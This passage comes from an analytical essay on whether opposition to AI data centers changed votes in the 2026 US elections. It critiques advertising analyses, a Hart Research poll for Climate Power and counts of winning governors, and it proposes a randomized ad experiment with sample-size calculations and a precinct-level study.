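The evidence on the other side has similar problems. After the election, Dave Vorland analyzed advertising data in a post on X. According to Reason, the analysis showed that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason treated this as the only real evidence against its view.

Candidates in difficult races buy more ads and look harder for a message that could win over the other party's voters. NPR found in the summer that ads about data centers clustered in states with competitive races. A Democrat in a conservative state could gain several points by attacking data centers and still win by only one, while a Democrat in a safe seat could ignore the subject and win by 30. A fair comparison would set each candidate's result against the one predicted from the district's past votes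 and the national swing. Reason's summary does not mention any such adjustment.

Reason's explanation was instead that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats could no longer stand out by attacking them. That is plausible, but it weakens Reason's own conclusion that voters punished Trump's party over the issue. If candidates in both parties opposed data centers, voters could punish Republicans over the issue only by holding Trump's views against candidates who had rejected those views. Some voters do treat every Republican as Trump's representative, but they may do so because of prices or the war rather than data centers.

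According to Reason, the New York Post reported on November 2, the day before the vote, that operatives in both parties thought messages against data centers were performing poorly and that candidates had begun to drop the subject. Campaigns often test messages by showing them to random groups of voters, which is better evidence than asking people what influenced them. But Reason cites no published tests, and operatives may want to play down a subject that has hurt their clients.

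Other professionals believed the opposite. MPR News reported that the Republican committee that warned AI companies about the Ohio Senate race called data centers a "sleeper issue for the entire election cycle", though the committee had reasons to exaggerate. The final advertising totals suggest that many Democrats still thought the subject was worth advertising on in the fall, although campaigns reserve airtime in advance and tend to copy one another.

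### The poll for Climate Power

Climate Power said that Democrats had won the argument over data centers. Its memo cited a post-election survey by the Democratic polling firm Hart Research. Voters in battleground districts favored Democrats over Republicans on AI data centers by 21 points, whereas neither party had an advantage in August. They also said, by 56% to 20%, that Trump and Republicans had put data centers ahead of the American people.

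The large change, from 0 to 21 points, happened while Democrats were spending more than $200 million on ads that mentioned data centers. Voters may well have learned from the ads which party was more opposed to data centers. That had not been obvious in August, when Republicans such as Greg Abbott were ordering restrictions of their own.

Voters can learn which party agrees with them and still vote as they had planned. Their choice of party can also affect whom they trust on data centers, since people who decided to vote Democratic because of prices would tend to trust Democrats more on other subjects, including one they had seldom thought about. Hart could test for this by comparing the change on data centers with the change on subjects that neither party advertised. If Democrats had also gained 15 points on transportation, for example, little of the 21-point advantage would have come from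 the data center campaign.

The same voters blamed AI data centers for worsening energy prices more than any other factor, including oil and gas companies and Trump. If that is accurate, it supports Reason's point that anger over bills and anger over data centers overlapped. But Climate Power chose which results to release, and the poll also found that voters viewed solar energy favorably by a net 53 points, which fits the group's aims.

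### Why agreement between candidates hides an effect

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, found that 32 of the 34 governors elected in races AP had called by November 6 supported stronger regulation or restrictions, AP reported. Twelve of the 34 supported bans or moratoriums.

This count is strong evidence of the positions politicians ended up taking, but it is weak evidence of why they won because it includes only winners. If 32 of the 34 runners-up also wanted tighter rules, the position did not distinguish winners from losers. In Wisconsin, for example, by October both nominees wanted to end the industry's tax exemption. If only ten of the runners-up had wanted tighter rules, the position would have been correlated with winning, but so would being a Democrat.

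Opposition to data centers can have a large effect on a race without showing up in the results. Suppose that any candidate who welcomed unlimited construction would lose 5 points. If both candidates in a close race promised restrictions to avoid that loss, a researcher who compared their results would find no effect, even though the threat of losing votes had changed what both promised.

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek panel that Democrats and Republicans differed little in areas where local votes restricted data centers in 2026, Mills reports. This suggests that many people voted for both a restriction and a Republican on the same ballot. Those choices were consistent if the Republican had also promised limits. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, expects the winners to try to keep such promises, including promises of moratoriums.

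The 12 winners who supported a ban or moratorium are more useful for research, because candidates disagreed more about stopping construction than about regulating it. But 12 is a small number, and each of those governors also differed from their opponents on prices, Trump and much else.

### A study that could settle the matter

Whether opposition to data centers changed votes depends on how people would have voted if data centers had not been an issue. Campaigns would probably have advertised about something else. Egan, in *Data Centers Are Suddenly Everywhere in Democratic Campaigns*, reported in August that Democratic operatives had looked for a villain other than Trump and had already tried Elon Musk and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Without data centers, they might have blamed high electricity bills on the utilities or on Republican energy policy. A good study would compare a message about data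 centers with the message that would have replaced it.

Researchers could do this in the next election with a randomized experiment. They would recruit voters in the spring, ask how they planned to vote and what they thought of data centers, and then assign them at random to three groups:

- one sees ads blaming a candidate for high electricity bills caused by data centers
- one sees ads blaming the same candidate for high bills without mentioning data centers
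- one sees ads unrelated to the election

After the election, the researchers would ask participants how they voted and check public records to see whether they had voted. Comparing the two groups that saw political ads would measure how much mentioning data centers adds to the effect of a complaint about prices. Comparing each of them with the group that saw unrelated ads would show whether either message worked. Repeating the experiment in races where the candidates disagree about data centers and in races where they agree would also test Reason's explanation for the weak results of Democratic ads.

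Each group in the experiment would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.01², or 39,000 people, to give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in a candidate's share of the vote. Asking people beforehand how they plan to vote would reduce that number, because most people vote as they intended. If the correlation between plans and votes were 0.9, each group would need only 1 − 0.9², or 19%, as many people, which is about 7,400 per group and 22,000 in total. People in all three groups would also see ordinary campaign ads, so the experiment would measure the effect of additional ads, not of the whole debate.

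Nobody can run that experiment on an election that is over. To study the 2026 election, the Annenberg Public Policy Center could re-interview the panel of more than 1,200 people whose views on data centers it recorded in both spring and summer. It could then check whether Republicans who opposed data centers in the spring deserted their party more often than Republicans who did not. With perhaps 250 people in each group, it could easily miss a difference of 4 percentage points.

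Precinct results cover many more voters. Researchers could compare the change in the vote from 2022 to 2026 near announced data center sites with the change near similar sites that developers considered but dropped before residents found out. If Republicans lost 6 points near the announced sites and 4 near the others, the estimated effect of a local dispute would be 2 points. That estimate would leave out voters who had no project nearby and knew about data centers only from news and ads, as most opponents apparently did.
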